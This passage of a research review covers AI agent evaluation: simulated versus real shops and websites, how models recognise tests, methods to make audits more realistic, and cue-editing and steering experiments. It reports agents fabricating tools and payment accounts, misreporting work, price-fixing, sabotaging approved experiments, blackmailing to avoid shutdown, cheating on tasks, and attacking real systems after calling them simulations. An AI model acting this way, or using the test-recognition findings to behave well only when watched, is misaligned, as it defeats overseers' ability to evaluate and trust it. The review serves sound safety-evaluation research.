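The tasks on live sites may also have been harder. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which tested agents only on live sites, average success fell by 31.6% from easy to medium tasks, so a moderate difference in difficulty could account for much of the gap between replicas and live sites.

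Many live websites block agents, so an agent's failure can reflect the site's restrictions as well as the agent's own limits, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out. Blocking can also make an agent look safer than it is, because the agent never reaches the page where it could cause harm. Live content also changes, and *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that the correct answer can change between runs, and predicts that sites will block automated visitors more strictly.

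A proper paired trial would run the same task on a live site and on a copy made at the same time. The site's owner could do this fairly easily and could let the test agent through the site's defences. Outside researchers would have to use only tasks that change nothing on the live site.

### A simulated business and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, has tested agents in both simulated and real businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a long period, finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. Each job is simple, but agents' performance often deteriorates over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human baseline on average, although results varied widely between runs, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend*.

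Anthropic and Andon Labs then opened a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, partly to see how the simulated results would carry over. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts and free items. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

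The shop was only partly real. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The customers were real, but they were Anthropic employees, who were unusually keen to trick the agent.

Other real machines had similar trouble. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six models and more than 500 users. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. One agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another made up a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart and kept describing it after a staff member challenged the claim.

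The title of PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* is stronger than this comparison supports. The simulated success and the shop's losses came from different models, and the two businesses had different customers, prices and help from staff. The shop was also run only once, and results varied widely even in simulation. The comparison is good evidence that real customers found weaknesses a tester should look for, but it does not measure how much the simulation overestimated an agent.

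The shop's results also changed quickly. Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after the team introduced newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Employees could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Two agents were ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions at a fixed price, which US law forbids, until another employee warned them.

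Andon Labs used what it had learned to make the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a new version with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. These changes make the simulation more relevant to a real business, but only a new comparison with real trials could show whether its scores are now better predictors of real performance.

Agents also misbehaved differently in the two settings. In a simulated version with competing machines, they fixed prices and lied during negotiations. Vending Times reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 earned the most there while breaking 11 agreements. The agents running real machines in the 2025 report mostly tended to please customers and make things up. But those machines ran older models and stood in the offices of different companies, so there was less opportunity for price-fixing. The difference therefore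 does not show that the simulation exaggerates such behaviour.

In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) explains why it is hard to compare models by having them run real businesses. The company's café in Stockholm lost money under Gemini 3.1 Pro and seemed to do better after GPT-5.5 took over. But Gemini had run it during the publicity around its opening, so the two models faced different conditions, and the company can't reopen the same café many times to compare them under the same ones.

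Andon Labs used simulation to repeat a single decision that an agent had made in reality. At a real radio station run by a Gemini model, a listener asked for a song associated with Nazi marches, and the agent played it. The company copied a station's history and simulated what came next, sending the same request to several models 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, although 25 trials without a failure are still consistent with a rate of up to about 11%. The simulation reproduced the real failure and estimated how often it would recur in that situation, but it can't show how many other failures the simulation would miss.

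### Robotics and the limits of pairing

Robotics has the longest record of checking simulated scores against real ones. Its researchers know many causes of the gap between the two. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) lists friction, air resistance, changes in light and sensor delays. Researchers can also repeat many physical tasks safely, because a robot that drops a block can pick it up again. The robot results discussed earlier suggest that simulation is often better at ranking controllers than at predicting their success rates, and the website scores fit the same pattern.

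The gap can still be very large. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on simulated Atari games and then had it play on a real computer, using a camera and an electronic keyboard. Its performance fell by 1,160%, measured relative to human-level performance. An agent trained directly on the real equipment reached about 49% of the human level, so it was possible to learn the games on that equipment. The first agent was trained in simulation, and an agent that was only tested there might not lose as much performance.

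The researchers chose games because losing one hurts nobody, and every other trial described here was also limited to tasks where failure is harmless. Zhan and colleagues used lamps because they could not safely rehearse failures with a hot burner, and the tool pilot used searches and calculations. Testers therefore have the least paired evidence about large payments, deletions and the other actions they most need to simulate.

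Results from harmless tasks may not carry over even to similar ones. Zhan and colleagues tested switching lamps on and off in a home, where the software reported the wrong state in 20 of 240 trials. They repeated the test in an office and a second home, with 120 and 80 trials, and found no false clearances in either the state the software reported or the lights' final state. The software at these two sites waited for a device to confirm a change before reporting it.

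A shop could run small versions of some of its riskier tasks in both simulation and reality. For example, its agent could refund a few cents to the shop's own card in both the simulated and the real payment system. This would show whether the simulator handles delays and errors correctly, but not whether the agent would send $5,000 to a persuasive stranger, because the larger amount and the stranger's pressure might change its behavior.

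## Studies of whether models can tell a test from deployment

Another weakness of testing an agent with a refund of a few cents to the shop's own card is that the agent may guess it is being tested. Several groups have measured how well models can tell tests from real work, and have tried to build tests that are harder to spot.

### Three measures of recognition

The simplest measure is stated awareness. A monitoring model reads the agent's reasoning and messages and flags any remark that the situation might be a test. Souly and colleagues used this measure on simulated jobs inside an AI company, where the agent had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is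 very weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test, because the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

How often models say they suspect a test is only a rough lower bound on how often they do suspect one. Souly and colleagues also counted passing and hypothetical remarks, and the models often went on to reason confidently as if the job were real.

The second measure is to show a model the transcript after a run and ask whether it comes from a test. The result is probably closer to an upper bound on how often models suspect a test without being asked. Researchers need to compare it with results for real transcripts, because models also mistake real work for tests. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it sometimes confidently rated them as tests.

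The third measure is the pairwise comparison that Souly and colleagues used and that Kissane and colleagues developed into the realism win rate. Because the judge has to choose between two transcripts, a general tendency to suspect tests affects the result less. If a judge that is looking for differences can't find any, an agent in the middle of a task is unlikely to notice them either, unless it is better at spotting tests than the judge.

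Souly and colleagues paired real sessions with simulated ones to separate clues in the environment from clues in the task. They took their own staff's Claude Code sessions, had a model summarise what each user wanted, and ran the same tasks in a simulated environment built on Petri. With the tasks matched, the best of three Claude models identified the simulated session 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance.

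The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, and the models often cited the high stakes. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* concludes that the new environment removed most of the environmental clues but left those in the task. In a later round that included Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from deployment data when asked.

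### OpenAI's comparison of tests, simulations and real use

Williams and colleagues made the largest comparison, using transcripts produced by GPT-5.2. For the simulated deployment, they took real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-5.2 generate a new final response. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as coming from a test or not. Other monitors searched the reasoning for statements about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the work will be graded or overseen.

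| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | States awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0.000% | 1.46% |
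| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0.000% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0.000% | 16.91% |

The classifier correctly labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test, including private ones that the model is unlikely to have seen. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

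The three measures produced very different results for the same test. In the tests for cheating, GPT-5.2 stated that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% of runs, but it reasoned about grading or oversight in 76%. A developer who monitored only explicit statements would have missed most of that reasoning. The zeros for the capability tests are less surprising, because the monitor checked specifically for awareness of alignment tests.

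The earlier formula for the effect of evaluation awareness shows how much this difference could affect a measured harm rate. Suppose that the classifier's verdicts match what the agent believes, and that the agent causes harm in 1% of the runs it takes for tests and 5% of the others. Its harm rate in deployment would be about 4.8%. A test that it recognised 99% of the time would give a rate of about 1.0%, while the simulated deployment would give one that differed from the deployment rate by about 0.01 percentage points. The classifier's verdicts are unlikely to match the agent's beliefs this closely, so the example shows only how large the error could be.

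The simulated conversations had a big advantage in seeming realistic, because everything before the last response was real and GPT-5.2 wrote both the original responses and the new ones. The result is good evidence that using real conversations removes the obvious clues that a model is being tested. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, for which Williams and colleagues tested their tool simulator separately.

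### Filters, real materials and more natural users

A tester without access to private conversations has to make an invented test more convincing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a realism filter for this purpose. A second model checks each message or tool result that the auditor model writes, and the auditor has to rewrite any that look implausible before the target model sees them. The filter is supposed to remove clues such as inconsistent tool results but keep what the test needs, such as an unusual amount of authority. The two are hard to separate, so the filter sometimes makes mistakes.

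Anthropic also rewrote the short instructions from which the auditor builds each scenario. It added specific names and places so the auditor had less to invent, removed statements that nobody was watching, and made the opportunity to misbehave appear later and less obviously. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 37.2%, the new instructions alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much unstated awareness fell.

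Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real materials to copy or adapt, including the standing instructions, tool definitions and codebases of real coding agents. They tried this on five scenarios, with ten runs of each. In every scenario, the agent had to fix a bug without changing the tests that checked its work, but one test was impossible to pass. This raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

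The judge's reasoning described tests as looking "too clean" much less often, which suggests why this worked. Inconsistent tool results came up slightly more often, probably because a large, real codebase was harder for the auditor to keep track of than a small one it had made up.

Real materials didn't help when the situation itself looked suspicious. In one scenario, the agent learns that a newer model is about to replace it and can prevent its own shutdown. Adding real materials left the win rate close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because judges also tend to suspect real conversations about harmful subjects.

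More realistic user messages barely improved the realism of whole audits. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of messages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to use as inspiration in tests for flattery, but this made little difference. In a companion experiment, the auditor could use a language model that imitated such messages. The win rate for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% target, but complete conversations looked no more realistic.

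In the companion experiment, the judge's reasoning cited unrealistic user behaviour as a clue in 7% of cases with the imitated messages, down from 21%. The judge still objected to the harmful subject matter. It also still objected to conversations that built up to a test too neatly, which better wording can't fix. For example, it noted that people in a mental health crisis rarely tell their story in such a tidy order.

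### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to correct such problems during the audit. Their method, critique refinement, uses copies of the target model as critic and judge each time the auditor acts:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target reads the draft in context and explains what would make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
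4. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like deployment.

In the main version, the auditor starts with four drafts and puts each through two rounds of criticism. The winning version of each draft then enters a knockout, and only the overall winner reaches the target. The researchers ran this on 149 Petri scenarios, and each target also judged how realistic its own tests were.

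| Target and judge | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The win rate rose for every target, but GPT-5.5 still picked out the test in 94% of comparisons. The targets also said less often that they were being tested, although GPT-5.5 rarely said so to begin with.

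Adding rounds of criticism helped much more than adding drafts. Sixteen rounds on a single draft raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 34% on a smaller set of scenarios, while choosing the best of up to eight uncriticised drafts barely changed it. This may be because a critic can point out a specific flaw for the auditor to remove, whereas new drafts by the same auditor are likely to repeat it.

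A variant of the method raised the win rate from 66% to 83%, further from the goal of 50%, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was both the target model and the judge. Haiku may tend to pick conversations with some feature that real ones lack, such as tidier writing.

### Running the target in a real coding program

The second method from Ahlqvist and colleagues is DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness). A harness is the program that connects a model to its tools and gives it standing instructions. Petri's auditor normally invents the tools and instructions, but DISH runs the target inside a real harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, and intercepts the traffic between the harness and the model. The instructions, tool definitions and automatic reminders are therefore genuine, though the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results.

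On 24 coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5, and from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. The increase for Opus 4.8 was not statistically significant. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, but for GPT-5.5 this was still only 9%.

These scenarios mostly involved high stakes, such as a chance for the agent to copy itself elsewhere, so the task itself could have revealed that it was a test. To rule this out, the researchers had the auditor re-create 50 real Claude Code sessions from their opening requests, then compared each re-creation with the original session. Neither method alone reached a 20% win rate with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so these models could still recognize the simulation when the task was ordinary. Combining the methods did not reliably help here.

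This result is much worse than the one Souly and colleagues obtained with earlier Claude models on matched tasks. The two studies used different environments and sessions, so the models' progress may not fully explain the gap. But another comparison by Ahlqvist and colleagues also suggests that later models are harder to fool. It set ordinary Petri's re-creations against all 50 real sessions, again with each model judging tests of itself. The win rate was 46.9% for Haiku 4.5, 31.3% for Sonnet 4.6, 21.8% for Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for Opus 4.8. An environment that fools one model may need more work before it can fool the next, so testers should measure its realism again for each release.

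### Starting from a real session

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* describes a method that starts from a real coding session, so most of the test doesn't have to be invented. The auditor steers the session towards a situation in which the agent might exceed its instructions, such as one where the agent's own login fails and a colleague's valid password is in a nearby file.

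Tests in which the auditor continued a real session had an average win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions themselves. Tests that the auditor wrote from scratch scored 29%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the continuations and their source sessions ran from −4.0 to +1.5 points, so a large loss of realism is unlikely. But all 90 continuations came from ten sessions, and the auditor added at most three exchanges to each, so the judge may have been responding mostly to the long, real beginning. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rate, which fits this explanation.

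### What realistic tests stop measuring

A tester can make any test look more real by removing the part that tests something, and critique refinement does this to some extent. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score from 0 to 1 how well each audit carried out its original instructions. With critique refinement, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. It fell less for the other targets in the main version, but for Sonnet 4.6 it fell from 0.89 to 0.79 after sixteen rounds of criticism.

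The researchers traced the steep drop for GPT-5.5 to its role as critic. When they replaced it with Opus 4.8 in that role only, the audits followed their instructions better. GPT-5.5 mentioned the specific purpose of the test in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Without that reminder, the auditor could turn a test of sabotage into an ordinary office scenario that didn't test for it.

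Drift doesn't explain all of the gain in realism. The win rates also rose in the scenarios where the audits followed their instructions about as well as before. But even an audit that stays on its subject can end up testing something different, because the critics made the scenarios slower, longer and less blunt. This changed which misbehaviour the audits found:

- Sonnet 4.6 went along with more harmful requests when they looked legitimate. It scored 5 or more out of 10 for this kind of behaviour in 19 audits, up from 4. In one scenario, it plays the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. It refused a blunt request nine times in the original version. In the realistic one, the customer wrote like any other shopper, and the model searched the listings and ranked the sellers before it objected.
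- Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work in long tasks. The number of audits with high scores for this group of behaviours rose from 5 to 14. In one of them, it said it had sent a notice to two people although it had no email tool.
- GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, with high scores in 5 audits, down from 13. In the original version of one scenario, it overrode an order to stand down and alerted a regulator about a power station's emissions. In the realistic version, nobody gave such an order and a manager was available, so it reported the problem through the proper channel.

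The scenarios differed in more than their realism, so the experiment can't show that Sonnet 4.6 had been hiding its bad behaviour or that GPT-5.5 had been acting out a villain's role. GPT-5.5 might have alerted the regulator again if the realistic audit had included the same order.

Anthropic found that the changes in Petri 2.0 also reduced unrequested action by several models, apparently because some of them missed the opportunity to misbehave. The auditor had placed it later in the test and surrounded it with ordinary material. A model can therefore look well behaved in a test like this because it didn't notice the opportunity.

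Making audits more realistic also uses computing power that could go into a wider search. With about as much computing power as critique refinement uses, Ahlqvist and colleagues let the ordinary auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and try several versions of each scenario. The worst version of each scenario showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audits. But with Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic version scored only 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same comparison. The wider search is probably better for finding as many faults as possible, at least while models rarely seem to adjust their behaviour to tests. Critique refinement makes more sense for a model that might be doing so.

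A deceptive model could also sabotage critique refinement, because the model being tested helps design the test. It might deliberately give bad advice or leave a signal that its other copies would recognise. The researchers saw no sign of this. Using a different model as critic would reduce the risk, but that model might not be able to identify what makes the target suspicious.

### Is the win rate reliable?

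An experiment with ten Petri transcripts showed judges each pair in both orders to measure their bias towards the second transcript. With Opus 4.5 as the judge, the test's win rate was 7 to 9 percentage points higher when it came second than when it came first. With Sonnet 4.5, it was 30 to 43 points higher. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 described the same transcript as a carefully constructed test when it came first and as genuine research when it came second.

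Showing every pair in both orders removes the advantage of coming second, but position bias still pulls win rates towards the 50% target and can make a crude test look fairly realistic. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript 40% of the time regardless of content, and spots the test in every other case. The test then wins 40% of comparisons when it comes second and none when it comes first, for an average of 20%. A judge that always picked the second transcript would give every test 50%.

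A second problem in the same experiment was that the results depended on how the judges compared transcripts. When they rated each transcript on its own, every test scored below every real conversation, which would imply a win rate of 0%. Pairwise comparisons gave win rates of 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5 and 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5, even after the order of the transcripts was balanced. It is unclear which method is closer to what an agent would notice, because an agent neither sees a real transcript beside its own nor is asked to rate its situation.

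Kissane and colleagues found that individual ratings clustered around a few values and sometimes labelled real sessions as tests, while the win rate varied more smoothly. The win rate is therefore more useful for detecting small improvements, but its absolute value is not necessarily accurate. Their 32.8% win rate came from Sonnet 4.5, the judge with the larger position bias.

Ahlqvist and colleagues answer part of the objection. They showed the transcripts in both orders and checked whether their results depended on using the target as the judge. When GPT-5.5 judged the coding tests of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judged those of GPT-5.5, both methods still improved realism, and combining them still worked best. A person who rated 65 of the transcripts without knowing which method had produced each one also found less stated awareness of being tested after critique refinement.

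These checks support the ranking of the methods more than the size of the gains. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found circular judgments, where a judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single realism score can represent such preferences. A careful tester would also compare the results of several judges.

### Equally realistic tests with different results

Even a perfectly measured win rate of 50% would not show that an agent behaves as it would in deployment. Suppose a simulated payment service approves every refund, while the real one rejects one in ten. Each approval looks genuine, so a judge has no reason to suspect the transcript. But the agent might respond to a rejection by trying another customer's card, and the test would never reveal this.

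The choice of scenarios also matters. The continuation audits used three scenarios whose average win rates differed by less than two percentage points, but the target behaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of runs, depending on the scenario and the model.

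## Experiments on how belief in a simulation changes behaviour

Making a test more realistic changes its result only if the agent acts differently when it believes it is in a simulation. To test this, researchers change what the agent believes about whether its environment is real and keep the task the same.

### Editing the cues in a transcript

The main method is to make copies of a recorded transcript that differ in a single cue. Researchers resample each copy many times from a point shortly before a harmful action and count how often the model still takes that action. With the refund agent, one copy might describe the payment service as live and another as a test system. Everything else is identical, so a difference in the rate of wrongful refunds must come from the cue or from chance.

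In September 2026 Anthropic reported experiments of this kind on three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests. Some continuations ran for several turns, with another Claude model making up the tool results, which can't match the original environment perfectly. The tested model also starts partway through its earlier actions, so it may carry on out of consistency, regardless of the cue.

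### Mythos 5 and signs of the real internet

Anthropic edited the tool results just before the point where Claude Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package, adding details such as genuine or fake security certificates. With the genuine details, the share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations. At an earlier point, when the model was still exploring, it did so in between 74% and 89% of continuations, and the added details made no significant difference.

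Mythos 5 stopped uploading the package by its original route only when the researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line that said the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

Belief therefore affected this model's behaviour, but only when the evidence left no room for doubt. This fits Kissane and colleagues' earlier caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain. A tester who makes a simulation somewhat more convincing and sees no change can't conclude that belief is irrelevant. Real systems rarely come with a statement that they aren't replicas, so a model that needs such a statement before it stops is dangerous outside a test.

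The effect of a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task also depended on its timing. It stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it was the last thing the model read, in 55% when one turn of the model's own work came after it, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also biased how the model read new evidence. If so, a warning in the opening prompt may have little effect by the hundredth step.

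The internal research model was slightly more sensitive to evidence. When the researchers replayed the moment when it had identified a company as real and stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when they made the company look fictitious. They also wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning for it. The model always backed off when they wrote that the setting was real, never when they wrote that it was simulated, and 14% of the time when they wrote a neutral sentence.

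Those are the largest effects in the study, but writing a belief into a model's reasoning is a stronger intervention than showing it evidence, because models tend to continue in line with what they have already written. The model might rarely reach the right belief by itself. When the researchers replayed its earlier attempt to work out whether the internet was real, in 75% of the replays it wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated.

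### Permission mattered more to Opus 4.7

Anthropic also resampled the transcript of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, with three different edits.

| Edit | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Any engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
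| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so the registration record could have had little effect on that belief. When the researchers asked, 89% of its answers described the company as real. But in 75% of its answers to another question, it claimed to have authorisation, usually because it thought the company had some arrangement with the organisers. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

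Testers therefore need to check more than whether an agent believes a system is real, because it may know that the system is real and still treat it as part of the exercise. The notice on the site mostly corrected that mistake. The operator's message worked better, but it was also an order, so the 0% may reflect obedience more than a change of belief.

In its August guidance, Anthropic advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. If the environment's isolation fails, such a claim becomes false, but an instruction still applies.

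### Replaying the incidents in a simulation

Resampling shows what a model does from one point in an existing run. To measure how often models reach such a point on their own, Anthropic used the hacking exercise it had built after the incidents, which can't be solved within the permitted scope. An automated auditor simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

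In every harmful run, the model described at least part of the scenario as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. The two newer models did severe harm only after describing the environment as a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do harm when they did.

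A model that has already settled on an attack might call the setting fake to justify it, and the transcript would look the same as if the belief had caused the attack. Such after-the-fact justification is a serious possibility for Mythos 5, because in the cue-editing results its statements about reality changed a great deal while its actions didn't.

Anthropic also points out that a model in a replica is correct to believe it is in a simulation. A model that recognises the simulation and attacks it harms nobody, and the exercise can't show whether the same model would recognise a real network as real. A language model wrote the messages from the supposed humans, and if they read that way, the tested model has good reason to conclude that it is in a simulation. The 31% could include many runs of this kind.

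Replaying the incident transcripts with newer models gave mixed results. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time. At the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours on the network, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time. Each replay tested only a single step continuing another model's work, so the results are weak evidence of what either model would do from the start.

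### Better behaviour in suspected tests

In other experiments, models behaved better when they had reason to think they were in a test. Concern about this grew with a well-known set of experiments from 2025, in which models in fictional scenarios would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original tests. Like the original result, this progress is hard to interpret, because a model that no longer blackmails anyone in a famous scenario may have become less inclined to blackmail or may have learned to recognise the scenario.

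Lynch and colleagues then tried new scenarios. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a fictional AI project and objects to an experiment that its team has approved. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a data file with zeros. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These results give no sign that suspicion improved its conduct, but 20 runs are too few to reliably detect even a fairly large effect in either direction.

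In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt agents into cheating and added an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

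This is the clearest evidence here of a model behaving better because of a cue that it is in a test, but it comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model may also have taken the line as a hint about what the graders wanted. Fable 5.2 did cheat on another task, which had an exploitable flaw but wasn't designed as a trap. If the pattern holds, a low cheating rate on obvious traps would be weak evidence of how the model does ordinary work.

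### Suppressing the belief inside the model

Researchers can also try to remove the suspicion without changing any of the text. They look for a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that is stronger when the text suggests a test. They then weaken that pattern while the model works, a technique called activation steering. If *h* is the set of activations at one layer of the model and *v* is the direction that represents suspicion of a test, the steered activations are:

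*h̃* = *h* + *λv*

A negative *λ* suppresses the model's suspicion that it is in a simulation, and a positive one strengthens it. If the model behaves worse with the suspicion suppressed, its ordinary test results may be too favourable.

Before several releases, Anthropic has tested how its models behave when their awareness of being evaluated is suppressed. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had limited effects on other tests, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In the same experiment on Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

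Anthropic raised two possible explanations for the rise in misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than its tests suggest. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a request looks contrived, in which case it would do the same with real users and the steering merely disabled a useful skill. According to thezvi, telling these explanations apart shouldn't be very difficult. One way would be to apply the same steering to recorded cases of real misuse. If the model also became more cooperative there, that would support the second explanation.

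Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always make its behaviour worse. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so did not increase self-preserving choices in either of the two models steered. The most suspicious model in that study, Claude Haiku 4.5, mentioned a test in 42.6% of cases and made self-preserving choices in only 12.7%. It might have been well behaved regardless, or only because it suspected a test, but steering was not feasible on that model, so the two explanations could not be separated.

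Steering is also imprecise. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), strengthening features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised a small open model's awareness of tests about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. A direction that researchers label "suspicion of a test" may therefore also represent other traits, which could cause the change in behaviour.

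*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a telltale marker in situations it treats as evaluations. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker and worked better than steering. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a model in deployment. This suggests that experimenters who want to remove a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated have to tell it explicitly that it is not.

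Published results are incomplete for the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But according to cheema, Anthropic's report on the model offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

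### Why the effects point in opposite directions

A model often believes both that it is being tested and that nothing in the test is real, but these beliefs can affect its behaviour differently. Believing that somebody is checking its conduct gives it a reason to behave well, while believing that there are no victims removes a reason to hold back. Which belief has more influence probably depends on what the agent thinks the test rewards. If a task includes an unguarded account, the obvious guess is that the testers want to see restraint. In a hacking exercise, the testers want the agent to capture the flag, so both beliefs favour the attack.

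If a test suite mixes tasks where suspicion lowers the harm rate with tasks where it raises it, the two effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose half the tasks are traps, in which suspicion lowers the rate from 5% to 1%, and half are hacking exercises, in which it raises the rate from 1% to 5%. The average is 3% whether or not the agent suspects a test, but suspicion makes the result for each half wrong by a factor of five. Testers should estimate the effect separately for each kind of task.

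Believing that a situation is simulated may lead the same model to behave well in some cases and badly in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes using an interpretability tool that turns a model's activations into readable text. The tool was applied to transcripts, most of which had raised concern during monitoring. In some, the model seemed to think it was being evaluated but never said so, and it behaved well. In others, it seemed to think that the environment was fake and had been set up to give it a chance to take an unauthorised action, and it took the action anyway.

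The second group doesn't fit the idea that a model behaves well whenever it thinks it is being graded. The title of the sycophancy paper offers one explanation, that models misbehave in tests to give researchers what they seem to want. The steering result links eagerness to please with alertness to tests, which is compatible with this explanation but doesn't show that a model misbehaved for that reason.

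### Training in simulated worlds

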